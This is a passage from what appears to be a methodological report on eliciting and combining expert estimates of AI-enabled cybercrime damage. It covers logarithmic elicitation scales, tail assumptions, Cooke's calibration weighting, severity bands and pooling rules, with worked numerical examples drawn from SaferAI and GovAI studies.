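If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range is a factor of 54 either way instead of 1,000. But they may not be independent, because someone who expects AI to transform cybercrime will probably give high numbers for attackers, attempts and damage alike. If the errors always moved together, the range would be the full factor of 1,000.

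If the expert knows the chance of success to within a factor of 1.5, including it widens the total's uncertainty only from a factor of 54 to a factor of 55. Learning more about one quantity helps only to a limited extent. If the expert could narrow the uncertainty in the number of attackers from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of 28.

This cause certainly contributes, given the ranges experts provide, but it explains only why a total is more uncertain than its parts, not why experts are so unsure about each part.

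### Guessing about AI that nobody has seen

SaferAI's experts disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI solved harder tasks. In 2025, the best AI models solved about 60% of the tasks in Cybench and at most 12.5% of those in BountyBench, so the experts had to guess what criminals would do with a system far better than any they knew. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts also had to guess how skill at hacking puzzles carries over to it.

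Part of the growing disagreement may come from how Murray and colleagues measured it. For example, three experts might think that AI will multiply the number of attempts by 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and that a stronger AI will have twice the effect. Their answers for the stronger AI would be 4, 6 and 8. The variance would be four times as large, but the highest answer would still be twice the lowest. The simulated totals still had a heavier tail after rescaling, which suggests that the experts did become less sure, but this evidence comes from nine people and one scenario.

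Extrapolation also has a large effect on damage estimates. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered about seven hours after the attack began. Halstead and Righetti calculated what might have happened if there had been no switch, no computer had been patched and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours. Damage would have reached $66 billion after six more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen. They consider the results of this simple model too high, and estimate that a worst-case version would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. With growth this fast, two experts whose assumptions about how long the worm spreads differ by seven hours would produce damage estimates that differ about sixtyfold.

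For other attacks, the gap between recorded and forecast damage is even wider. A catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cut off around 100 million people for about a week, according to a summary of a report by Matthew van der Merwe on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Disagreement about motives and skill

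GovAI's worm study put the chance that any criminal team would release a destructive worm if it could at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Halstead and Righetti think worms are a bad way for criminals to make money. A worm that spreads everywhere attracts the police and may hit computers in the country that shelters the gang. The gang would also have to negotiate with a huge number of victims. Russia rarely prosecutes such groups, but it arrested members of one after an attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. No criminal group has released a worm that it could expect to cause destruction across whole countries, although some were very likely able to between 1998 and 2008.

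The number could be higher because there are many criminal teams and only one would have to attack. The class also includes terrorist organisations, which may not care about money. Individual hackers released between four and nine worms for destructive reasons from 1998 to 2005. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if teams had the same mix of motives as individuals, the chance would be roughly 2–17% a year, still far below the survey medians.

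Some of this gap may come from different estimates of how many teams there are. Suppose everyone agreed that each team has a 0.1% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing would be about 10% with 100 teams and about 63% with 1,000. The survey's estimate of the number of teams runs from 100 to 1,000, so people who agree about motives could still give very different answers.

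The evidence about skill is also ambiguous. North Korea built WannaCry with an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether its hackers lacked the skill to develop a similar one or did not want to waste their own on a worm. They estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, which a state team with $10 million could afford. Yet states pay brokers millions for these exploits, which suggests that even states find them hard to make. Two people with the same evidence could therefore reasonably give quite different estimates of the chance that North Korea could develop one.

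Real disagreement is the hardest cause to measure. Only four experts took part in the survey's second wave, and when two of them gave different estimates, a reader cannot tell from the numbers whether they disagreed about the facts or understood the question differently.

### Whether probabilities only look easier

A sceptic could argue that experts disagree just as much about probabilities, and that the 100% limit hides this disagreement. In the ransomware scenario, for example, every step had a baseline chance of at least 50%, so no expert could estimate that AI would more than double the chance of any step.

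Odds allow a fairer comparison because they have no upper limit. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Estimates of 60% and 90% differ by a factor of 1.5 in probability but by a factor of 6 in odds.

On this scale, the worm survey supports the sceptic. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1–5% chance of being able to build an elite exploit, which is odds of between 1 to 99 and 1 to 19. Others said more than 50%, which is better than even odds. The two groups' odds therefore differed at least 19-fold, and those of some pairs of experts may have differed more than 99-fold. Too few people answered to show how common such gaps are, but experts clearly do not always agree about probabilities.

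For a misuse estimate, however, odds are the wrong measure, because expected harm is proportional to probability. An expert who says 90% instead of 60% raises expected harm by only half, although the odds are six times higher. Saying 50% instead of 1% raises it fifty-fold, as much as if there were fifty times as many attackers. Because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, estimates stay close together when each step of an attack is already likely to succeed, as in the ransomware scenario. This limit narrows the range much less for attacks that are rare because very few people can carry them out.

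## Asking experts about quantities on a logarithmic scale

Experts' estimates of a quantity can differ a hundredfold, so the question has to allow for answers that far apart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. Estimates of $1 million and $100 million for the cost of an attack are therefore far apart on the scale, while estimates of $1 billion and $1.099 billion, which nearly agree, are close together, although both pairs differ by $99 million.

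The scale also limits what people can express. Suppose an expert marks an answer on a line 20 centimetres long. If the line runs evenly from zero to $100 million, $100,000 is 0.2 millimetres from the left end and $1 million is 2 millimetres. If the line runs logarithmically from $10,000 to $100 million, every factor of ten takes up five centimetres.

### Five steps from a question to a number

The table shows how an analyst could ask about the damage from a successful ransomware attack.

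| Step | What the expert sees | What the analyst computes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the unit | "Damage means recovery costs plus ransom, for one company and one successful attack. Lost sales do not count." | Nothing yet, but the other factors must use the same unit |
| Find the order of magnitude | Boxes from "under $10,000" to "over $10 billion", each ten times the last. "Which can you rule out? Which is most likely?" | A rough range, for catching slips such as a missing zero |
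| Ask for quantiles | "What amount do 1 in 20 attacks stay below? What amount do 1 in 20 exceed? What amount do half exceed?" | The logarithms of the answers, their spread σ, and then the mean |
| Ask for multipliers | "With this AI system, how many times as much would a typical attack cost?" | The baseline times the multiplier |
| Ask about the tail | "One in how many attacks would cost more than $1 billion?" | The tail index, and whether the fitted curve agrees |

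SaferAI's panel partly followed this approach. Murray and colleagues fixed the scenario and asked experts for ranges, but the experts gave values instead of multipliers and were not asked about extreme losses.

The unit has to specify whether the question is about a single attack or the average attack. An expert could be confident that the average attack costs between $500,000 and $2 million and still expect single attacks to cost anywhere from $10,000 to $50 million. SaferAI asked about the average, but an analyst who wants to estimate extreme losses has to ask about single attacks.

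Experts rule out boxes before giving a precise number because people hold on to the first number they think of. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* lists this habit, called anchoring, among the reasons judgement about novel events fails, along with relying on events that come easily to mind. An expert who has just read about NotPetya may start at $10 billion and not move far enough from it. Ruling out boxes first makes the expert consider both ends of the scale.

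Asking for quantiles is safer than asking for a "best guess", because people use that phrase for different things. According to *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, researchers often treat the best estimate as a median, but Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value. For a lognormal with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of $0.1, $1 and $10 million, the most likely value is about $140,000, the median is $1 million and the mean is $2.7 million. Asking for the mean would require the expert to weigh rare losses in their head, which the analyst can do with a formula.

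If every expert gives a multiplier on the same baseline, their doubts about the baseline do not get mixed up with their views on AI. Multipliers also make mistakes easier to notice. The SaferAI panellist whose estimate was a third of the baseline would have had to write "0.33 times", which means that AI makes attackers less effective.

A baseline can itself become an anchor. Murray and colleagues tested this on one reviewer of their baseline figures and warned him that some might be false. They had estimated a 50% chance of running malicious code on the victim's systems, but showed him 85%. He called the figures a little high and suggested about 60%. This is closer to the original, but nobody knows what he would have said without seeing the 85%. The test covered only probabilities, so it provides little evidence of how strongly a baseline would influence estimates of the number of attackers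 or the amount of damage.

The tail question adds information that the other answers leave out. If an expert says that a share p₁ of attacks cost more than x₁, and a share p₂ cost more than a larger amount x₂, the tail index between the two points is

α = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(x₂/x₁)

Suppose the expert has said that 5% of attacks cost more than $10 million. The next table shows the effect of three possible answers about losses above $1 billion, if the same power law continues beyond that point.

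| Attacks costing more than $1 billion | Tail index α | Loss that 1 in 1,000 attacks exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5 | $25 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.0 | $500 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | $136 million |

Converting such small probabilities into years makes them easier to check against history. If there are 100 successful attacks a year, a probability of one in 200 means a billion-dollar loss every two years, one in 2,000 means every 20 years, and one in 20,000 means every 200 years. The records can rule out the first but can hardly distinguish between the other two.

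### The same three answers with three different tails

If an analyst doesn't ask the expert about the tail, the curve fitted to the expert's other answers determines it. For example, a lognormal exactly fits the answers of the expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% points are $0.1 million, $1 million and $10 million. An analyst who expects heavier tails can use the same lognormal up to $10 million and a Pareto tail with α = 1 above it, which fits those answers equally well.

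The third option is the PERT distribution, a bounded beta curve that dates from 1962, when it described how long tasks in a project would take. It needs a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and its mean is

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

| Curve | Mean | Loss that 1 in 1,000 attacks exceeds | Attacks costing more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | $4 million | $16 million | none |
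| Lognormal | $2.7 million | $76 million | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Lognormal with a Pareto tail (α = 1) | infinite | $500 million | 1 in 2,000 |

With 100 successful attacks a year, the lognormal implies a billion-dollar loss about once every 25,000 years, and the Pareto tail implies one every 20 years. The expert's answers about the middle 90% of attacks give no reason to prefer either curve.

The PERT row treats $1 million as the most likely value, as SaferAI would, with a minimum near zero and a 95% point of $10 million. The maximum then has to be about $20 million, which no attack can exceed. The mean is still higher than the lognormal's, because half of all attacks now cost more than $3.3 million. If the analyst treats $1 million as the median instead, no PERT curve fits, because even the most lopsided one, with a minimum of zero, has a 95% point only 3.5 times its median, and the expert's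 is ten times the median.

SaferAI fitted PERT curves to the experts' uncertainty about averages, not to the spread of single losses. It kept each expert's best guess as the most likely value and used a computer to find the minimum and maximum that best matched the expert's stated range. A PERT curve has an upper limit, which is easier to defend for an average than for a single attack. But if rare disasters account for much of an average, the average could also be far higher than an expert's highest plausible value, and a PERT curve gives little probability to such values.

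Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates fat-tailed risk. They used beta curves throughout to keep the model simple, but list lognormal and gamma curves as alternatives for costs. They also list a two-loop simulation as a possible extension, in which the outer loop would draw a possible average from the expert's uncertainty and the inner loop would draw individual attacks around it. They note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount rather than its expected value. To calculate that probability, an analyst has to choose a shape for the tail.

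### How hydrologists ask about extremes

People who design dams and drains need to know about floods larger than any on record, so hydrologists have long asked experts about the tail directly. The statisticians Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn asked an expert hydrologist to estimate the daily rainfall that a site would get once in 10, 100 and 1,000 years. They asked first for the 10-year amount, then for the increase from the 10-year to the 100-year amount, and then for the increase from the 100-year to the 1,000-year amount. Asking for increases prevented the expert from accidentally giving a smaller amount for a rarer event.

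Coles and Tawn converted the expert's answers into the parameters of an extreme value distribution and combined them with the site's rainfall record. Their 95% interval for the 100-year rainfall was about half as wide as the interval from the record alone. The expert knew about rainfall at many similar places, so the answers added real information. An expert on computer worms has only a few past cases to draw on, and a confident guess would narrow the interval without making it more accurate.

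An expert's quantiles can also reflect causes that are too complicated to model. The height of a river depends on the soil around it, the shape of its bed and how much people have built nearby, and data on these may be missing. Gaioni (2010) suggests asking someone who knows the river for quantiles of its height, which indirectly include some of that person's knowledge. Similarly, an expert's quantiles for cybercrime damage can reflect backups, insurance and negotiating habits that nobody has measured.

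Rainfall records can also be used to check how far good estimates of the middle of a distribution can be trusted for the extremes. In *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (2017), an expert estimated how much rain falls on the wettest day of the year at a weather station in Corsica, based on a station nearby. The expert put the 25%, 50% and 75% points at 75, 100 and 150 millimetres. In the station's 29 years of records, the median was 108 millimetres and 17 years fell between 75 and 150, so the expert described ordinary years fairly well.

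But the estimated extremes depend on the curve fitted to the expert's answers. A bell curve with the expert's median and the same width between the outer points would put the one-in-100-year maximum at about 230 millimetres. Two of the 29 years exceeded that, at 275 and 316 millimetres. A lognormal through the same answers would put it at about 330 millimetres, which no year exceeded.

### Overconfident ranges and the fourth question

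The ranges experts give often fail to contain the true value. Researchers commonly ask for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound, and tell experts in advance which percentiles the bounds should represent. The IDEA protocol adds a fourth question, in which experts state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that their range contains the true value.

Stating a confidence level can make people reconsider a narrow range. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, required experts' ranges to meet a minimum level of confidence and compared their answers before and after a group workshop. The experts were less certain afterwards, which the paper presents as evidence that workshops reduce overconfidence. Wider ranges alone do not prove this, because an analyst needs the true answers to know whether the earlier ranges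 were too narrow.

Experts pick different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level, and the logarithmic scale matters for this conversion too. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 15 criminal groups, with a range of 8 to 60. The table converts this range to 90% confidence by treating the best guess as the median and stretching each side separately.

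| Confidence the expert stated | 90% range, stretched on an ordinary scale | 90% range, stretched on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 to 73 | 7 to 89 |
| 50% | −2 to 125 | 3 to 441 |

At 80% confidence, the two methods nearly agree. At 50%, the ordinary scale gives a negative number of criminal groups, while the logarithmic scale gives a possible range with an upper end more than three times as high. The stated confidence therefore has a large effect on the result, although people find it hard to judge. If an expert claims 100% confidence, the analyst would have to ask again, because a lognormal has no maximum.

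### Test questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" at Delft University of Technology to measure experts' accuracy. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. Testing experts is useful because, according to the study of the IDEA protocol, in many fields experience, education and recommendations from colleagues do not correlate with how well experts judge uncertain quantities.

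Cooke's calibration score measures how often the truth falls where an expert said it would. If experts give 5%, 50% and 95% points, their answers divide the possible values into four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share that actually falls into interval i, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of questions, then

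calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and nine of the true values fall inside the 90% ranges while one lies above. If five of those nine fall on one side of the expert's medians and four on the other, the score is about 0.68. If another expert's ranges contain only five of the ten true values, with two below and three above, and those five split two to three around the medians, the score is about 0.014, almost fifty times lower.

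An expert could score well on calibration by giving extremely wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are. Aspinall (2013) explains in the lecture *expert elicitation procedure* that the analyst takes a range spanning the whole group's answers and measures how far each expert's distribution departs from an even spread across it. For quantities that cover several orders of magnitude, Cooke's method makes this spread even over the logarithm of the quantity.

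The choice of scale can change which experts look well informed. Suppose a panel's range runs from $10,000 to $1 billion. One expert's three points are $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and another's are $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Each expert's range covers a factor of 100, and both score 0.56 on the logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale the first scores 4.7 and the second 2.5, so the analyst would reward the first expert for giving lower numbers.

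*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) favors seed questions about future events over questions about the past, and questions from the same field as the target over loosely related ones, although they are harder to write. Asking more questions measures an expert better, but beyond some number, extra questions may add nothing. *Expert Status and Performance* tested experts with five to ten factual questions and rescaled the answers so that one wild guess could not dominate an expert's score.

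For cyber misuse, an analyst could ask experts what losses the FBI's complaint centre will report next year, or how many claims above $5 million will be in the next NetDiligence study. The answers would show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow for ordinary quantities, but would show less about how well the expert can predict what criminals will do with an AI system that does not exist yet. They also couldn't test the expert's tail estimates, because it would take thousands of answered questions to check whether true values exceed the expert's 99.9th percentiles one time in a thousand.

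The method has long been used in other fields. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of seed questions, or about 13 each. Hemming describes how the Australian Department of Defence combined it with the IDEA protocol for a reliability assessment, so a misuse panel could use both. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises as preparation, but weighted all the experts equally in its simulation.

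### Severity bands

When a survey covers many kinds of harm, asking for quantiles of each would take too long, so researchers ask experts to spread probability over a few wide bands. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds about 24 risks from AI, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk they knew about, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. For financial losses, the levels were:

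- **Negligible:** under $10,000
- **Minor:** $10,000 to $1 million
- **Substantial:** $1 million to $100 million
- **Severe:** $100 million to $10 billion
- **Catastrophic:** $100 billion to $10 trillion or more

Each of the middle three bands covers a factor of 100, and no band covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic band originally began at $10 billion, but after a pilot with six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A sixth band would have closed the gap, but they judged that it would make the survey harder without improving it much.

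Their reason for raising the limit implies that losses from many separate events add up. If so, the combined losses from ordinary crime could count as a catastrophe. At GovAI's estimate of $500 billion a year, cybercrime would cost $2.5 trillion over five years, and AI would reach the catastrophic band if it caused 4% of that. An expert who considered only single disasters would have left these combined losses out of the estimate.

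The survey's main summary, mean severity, also doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), dangerous AI capabilities, which include skill at hacking and weapons design, had a mean severity of 3.49, roughly the border between substantial and severe, or $100 million. But the experts also gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If all the harm were financial, with catastrophes starting at $100 billion, that chance alone would add at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss, more than 200 times the $100 million implied by the mean. Competition between AI developers had the same mean severity but a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, which lowers the expected loss by about $5 billion if each catastrophe costs $100 billion.

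These dollar figures are only illustrations. An outcome also counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused a global collapse of democracy, and experts may have had different harms in mind. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the tails. Most thought the expected harm was around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

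To calculate an expected loss from bands, the analyst must assume how losses are distributed within each band. In the severe band, the average is about $5 billion if losses are spread evenly over dollars, $2.1 billion if they are spread evenly over the logarithm, and $470 million if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The problem is worse in the open-ended top band, where the average also depends on the upper limit the analyst chooses. Small probabilities are also difficult to capture, because experts who share out 100 points will probably use whole numbers, and a single point in the top band adds at least $1 billion to the expected loss.

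Some proposals use bands for probabilities as well. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses a ten-level matrix, with severity and probability bands that both span orders of magnitude. This is quicker than a full simulation, but the result can be no more precise than the bands.

### Where logarithmic scales mislead

A logarithmic scale cannot represent quantities that are zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Since this does not currently happen, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. The analyst has to ask how likely such attacks are to begin, and then how many there would be if they did.

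Losses can also be zero. In SaferAI's ransomware example, 70% of victims pay nothing and the average ransom is $165,000, so those who pay lose $550,000 on average. An expert who draws a range on a logarithmic scale will naturally think only of the victims who pay. Unless the analyst multiplies the expert's estimate by 30%, the share of victims who pay, the result will be more than three times too high.

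Steps of ten are also too coarse to capture moderate changes. If AI doubled the number of attacks, the increase would be serious, but on a logarithmic scale it would be less than a third of the way to the next box. Two experts who choose the same box could disagree about whether AI has any effect at all, so the multiplier question has to follow.

Unfamiliar units make estimation harder. An expert who deals with incidents every week may not know whether a criminal group makes 200 or 2,000 attempts a year, but could say whether four or forty a week sounds right. Asking for the logarithm itself, such as "5.3" for $200,000, would add a calculation that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Experts should see ordinary dollar amounts and counts, and the analyst can take the logarithms afterwards.

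Readers of the results can also mistake the midpoint of a range on a logarithmic chart for the average. A range from $100,000 to $10 million has its midpoint at $1 million on such a chart. For a lognormal distribution, that is the median, and the mean is 2.7 times higher. The error grows as the range widens. An analyst who publishes such a chart should print the mean next to it and state the tail assumption used to calculate it.

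## Combining experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

The analyst has to combine, or pool, the panel's answers into one estimate. The choice of pooling method hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but it can change the result forty-fold when one answer is hundreds of times higher than another.

### Pooling single numbers

Suppose five experts estimate the average damage from a successful attack at 2, 3, 5, 10 and 1,000 million dollars. The last column shows what happens if the fifth expert says 10,000 million instead.

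| Rule | Formula | Result | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 204 | 2,004 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| Median | the middle answer | 5 | 5 |

The fifth expert contributes 200 of the 204 in the arithmetic mean. The median would be the same if that expert had said 11 or 11 billion. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts back, rises by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold rise in one answer. It is useless if anyone answers zero, because the result is then zero whatever the other experts said.

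### Pooling whole distributions

If the experts also give ranges, the analyst can fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. In these formulas, fᵢ is expert i's probability density, Qᵢ(p) is the value that expert i thinks the quantity will fall below with probability p, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

- **Linear pool, or mixture:** f(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)
- **Logarithmic pool:** f(x) = c × Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ, where c makes the total probability 1
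- **Quantile averaging:** Q(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p)

The linear pool, which *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) traces to work by Stone in the early 1960s, is equivalent to picking one expert at random and drawing a value from that expert's curve. The logarithmic pool multiplies the curves, so it favours values that all the experts find plausible. If one expert gives a value zero probability, the pool does too. SaferAI's PERT curves have upper limits, so a logarithmic pool of them would rule out everything above the lowest limit on the panel. The logarithmic pool's advantage over the linear pool is that new evidence has the same effect whether the analyst updates each expert's curve before pooling or updates the pool afterwards.

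To compare the three, suppose that each of the five experts has a lognormal curve with the median given above and is 90% sure of being within a factor of 3. With equal weights, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Rule | Mean | Median | 90% range | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 255 | 5.5 | 1.1 to 1,570 | 10% |
| Quantile average | 255 | 204 | 68 to 612 | 0.9% |
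| Logarithmic pool | 16 | 12.5 | 4.2 to 37 | almost zero |

The quantile average has a median of $204 million, which all five experts consider very unlikely. Four are at least 95% sure that the figure is below $30 million, and the fifth is 95% sure that it is above $333 million. The mixture gives the fifth expert a one-in-five chance of being right. That expert puts half of their probability above $1 billion, so the mixture has a 10% chance of exceeding that amount, compared with less than 1% under quantile averaging.

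Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles still give the same mean. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this is always so, and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. The choice between them therefore changes the estimated chance of a disaster but not the expected harm. Averaging the logarithms of the quantiles instead, which may seem natural for heavy-tailed harms, gives the same result in this example as the logarithmic pool, and the mean falls from $255 million to $16 million.

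Experts can also agree on the median and differ only about the tail. Suppose all five put the median cost of a single attack at $1 million, but four put the 95% point at $10 million and the fifth puts it at $1 billion. Every rule for combining single numbers gives $1 million when applied to the medians. The lognormal means, from the earlier table, are $2.7 million for the first four and $6.8 billion for the fifth, so the mixture has a mean of about $1.4 billion, 99.8% of which comes from the fifth expert. If that expert's curve had a Pareto tail with α at or below 1, the mixture's mean would be infinite, however small the expert's weight. Quantile averaging also reflects the fifth expert's tail in this case, giving about a 2% chance of a loss above $1 billion, compared with 1% for the mixture.

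### Weights based on performance

Equal weights assume that every expert is equally likely to be right. Cooke's classical model uses the test questions described earlier to calculate unequal ones:

wᵢ ∝ calibrationᵢ × informationᵢ, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

The analyst chooses the group of experts whose mixture scores best on the same questions. Suppose the four lower experts each have the calibration score of 0.68 from the earlier example, the fifth has 0.014, and all are equally informative. The fifth expert's weight falls to 0.5%, and the weighted mean of the five estimates falls from 204 to 10. If the fifth expert instead scores 0.68 and the other four score 0.014, the fifth expert's weight is 92% and the mean is 924.

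Wilson, Farrow and colleagues note in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) that this method often gives weight to only a few experts, and in many cases to just one. For heavy-tailed harm, one person's opinion about the tail could therefore determine the estimate, even though a few dozen test questions cannot show whether that person judges tails well.

Some analysts weight experts by how they rate themselves, which needs no test questions. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a model of cyber risk, does this for eight experts who estimated how well security controls work. It uses a mixture to preserve their disagreement but takes the lowest of four central values as its single estimate, so the final result does not reflect the disagreement. Choosing the lowest value is cautious when estimating how well a defence works, but when estimating damage the cautious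 choice would be the highest.

### Whether the outlier is informed or mistaken

People who want to keep the outlier argue that an analyst who cannot tell which expert is right should allow for the possibility that any of them is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3.2%, but the essay recommends the plain average, 5.5%. If each expert has an even chance of being right, 5.5% gives the correct expected harm. The expert who says 1,000 may be the only one who has thought about an attack spreading through a shared supplier. The other four may have based their answers on the incidents they see at work.

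The other side argues that extreme answers are usually mistakes. For example, an expert who means $1 million but is working in thousands will write 1,000. Correcting that answer to 1 lowers the mean from 204 to 4.2. In SaferAI's pilot, two of the seven people who answered every question had misread what was being asked. Large disagreements are also common when nobody expects a disaster. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 datasets and found more extreme disagreements than a bell curve would produce. The paper recommends averaging the mean and the median. For the five experts, that gives 104.5, so the outlier still accounts for most of the result. The rule works well for the distributions in the paper, but most of those have much thinner tails than a power law.

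Much of this dispute is about how likely the outlier is to be right. If the analyst gives the fifth expert a probability w of being right and otherwise uses the other four experts' average of 5, expected damage is 1,000w + 5(1 − w). Equal weights (w = 20%) give 204, and w = 5% gives about 55. The geometric mean of 12.5 corresponds to w = 0.75%, and the median corresponds to w = 0. An analyst who uses the geometric mean to estimate expected harm is therefore treating the outlier as almost certainly wrong, perhaps without realizing it.

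The two sides also judge success differently. Robust rules, such as the median, often produce forecasts that are closer to what happens, because most outcomes of a heavy-tailed quantity are far below the mean. In the earlier example with a median of $1 million and a mean of $50 million, a forecaster who always said $1 million would usually be closer to the actual outcome than one who always said $50 million, but would underestimate total damage by a factor of 50. To estimate expected harm, the analyst should use the mixture, ask the outlying expert for reasons and, if doubts remain, give that expert a lower weight and state it openly.

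### What expert panels show

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compares these rules on 49 panels held since 2006. The table scores each pooled distribution for calibration and information, as the classical model scores individual experts. A panel fails at the 5% level if its calibration score is below 0.05. The forecast is the median of the pooled distribution, and its relative error is its distance from the true value divided by the true value.

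| | Mixture, performance weights | Mixture, equal weights | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels that fail the test at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Panels that fail at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average information score | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Arithmetic mean of relative errors | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1,472 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Quantile averaging gave the narrowest ranges, but in more than half the panels they were too narrow or in the wrong place. Its forecasts were almost 400 times worse than those of an equal-weight mixture when errors were averaged with the arithmetic mean, and about 1.5 times worse with the geometric mean. A few enormous misses cause the larger figure, so the comparison of pooling rules has the same problem with outliers as the experts' estimates.

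Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of two mixtures of the experts' distributions were close to 200.

These results support using the mixture as a distribution and its median as a forecast, but they do not show whether its mean is accurate. Cooke's comparison scores only the median, which can be far from the mean. In the example with five experts, the mixture's median is 5.5 and its mean is 255. Checking the mean would take a long record of heavy-tailed outcomes, which misuse analysts do not have.

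Performance weights also did better than equal weights on questions that the analysts had not used to set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated weights from about 80% of each panel's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the higher combined score for accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 panels. They were slightly less accurate (0.43 against 0.54 on the calibration score), but their ranges were much more informative.

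Adding experts does not solve the problem if the analyst averages their best guesses. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with at least ten experts each. The running average of their 10,189 relative errors never settled, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. Averaging the medians was barely better than choosing an expert at random, and larger panels tended to have slightly larger errors, though the link was weak. However, experts in larger panels tended to give more accurate ranges. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, therefore recommends pooling distributions and never single estimates, whatever the weights.

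Quantile averaging has performed well elsewhere. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tested it on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a 2017 study by Busetti that found it beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when individual forecasts had large biases. Growth and inflation forecasts usually overlap, so a mixture of them may be wider than necessary, and narrowing it can help. Estimates of AI misuse that differ a hundredfold are more like the panels in which narrow ranges missed the truth.

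### One expert at a time, or factor by factor

A misuse estimate multiplies several factors that each expert has to estimate, so the analyst also has to decide whether to pool the experts' answers before or after multiplying. SaferAI multiplies first, using one expert's answers for all the factors in each draw of its simulation. Murray and colleagues do this to preserve the correlations between an expert's answers, since the expert's general view of AI can push them up or down together.

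If mₑ,ₖ is expert e's mean for factor k, the two methods give these expected totals for a panel of n experts:

- **One expert at a time:** (1/n) Σₑ Πₖ mₑ,ₖ
- **Factor by factor:** Πₖ [(1/n) Σₑ mₑ,ₖ]

Suppose eight of nine experts think that AI will not change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes or the damage per attempt, and the ninth thinks that it will multiply each by 10. If the analyst keeps each expert's three estimates together, total harm rises 1,000-fold with a probability of one in nine and otherwise stays the same, so the average is 112 times the baseline. If the analyst instead picks an expert at random for each factor separately, each factor's average is 2 and the average total is 2³ = 8 times the baseline. The 1,000-fold rise then happens only if the ninth expert is picked for all three factors, which has a probability of one in 729.

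Mixing can also make the total too high. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers who each cause $1 million in damage, and another expects one attacker who causes $100 million. Both expect $100 million in total. Mixing their attacker counts and their damage estimates separately gives an average of 50.5 attackers and $50.5 million each, or about $2.6 billion in total. A quarter of the draws combine 100 attackers with $100 million each, which neither expert believes.

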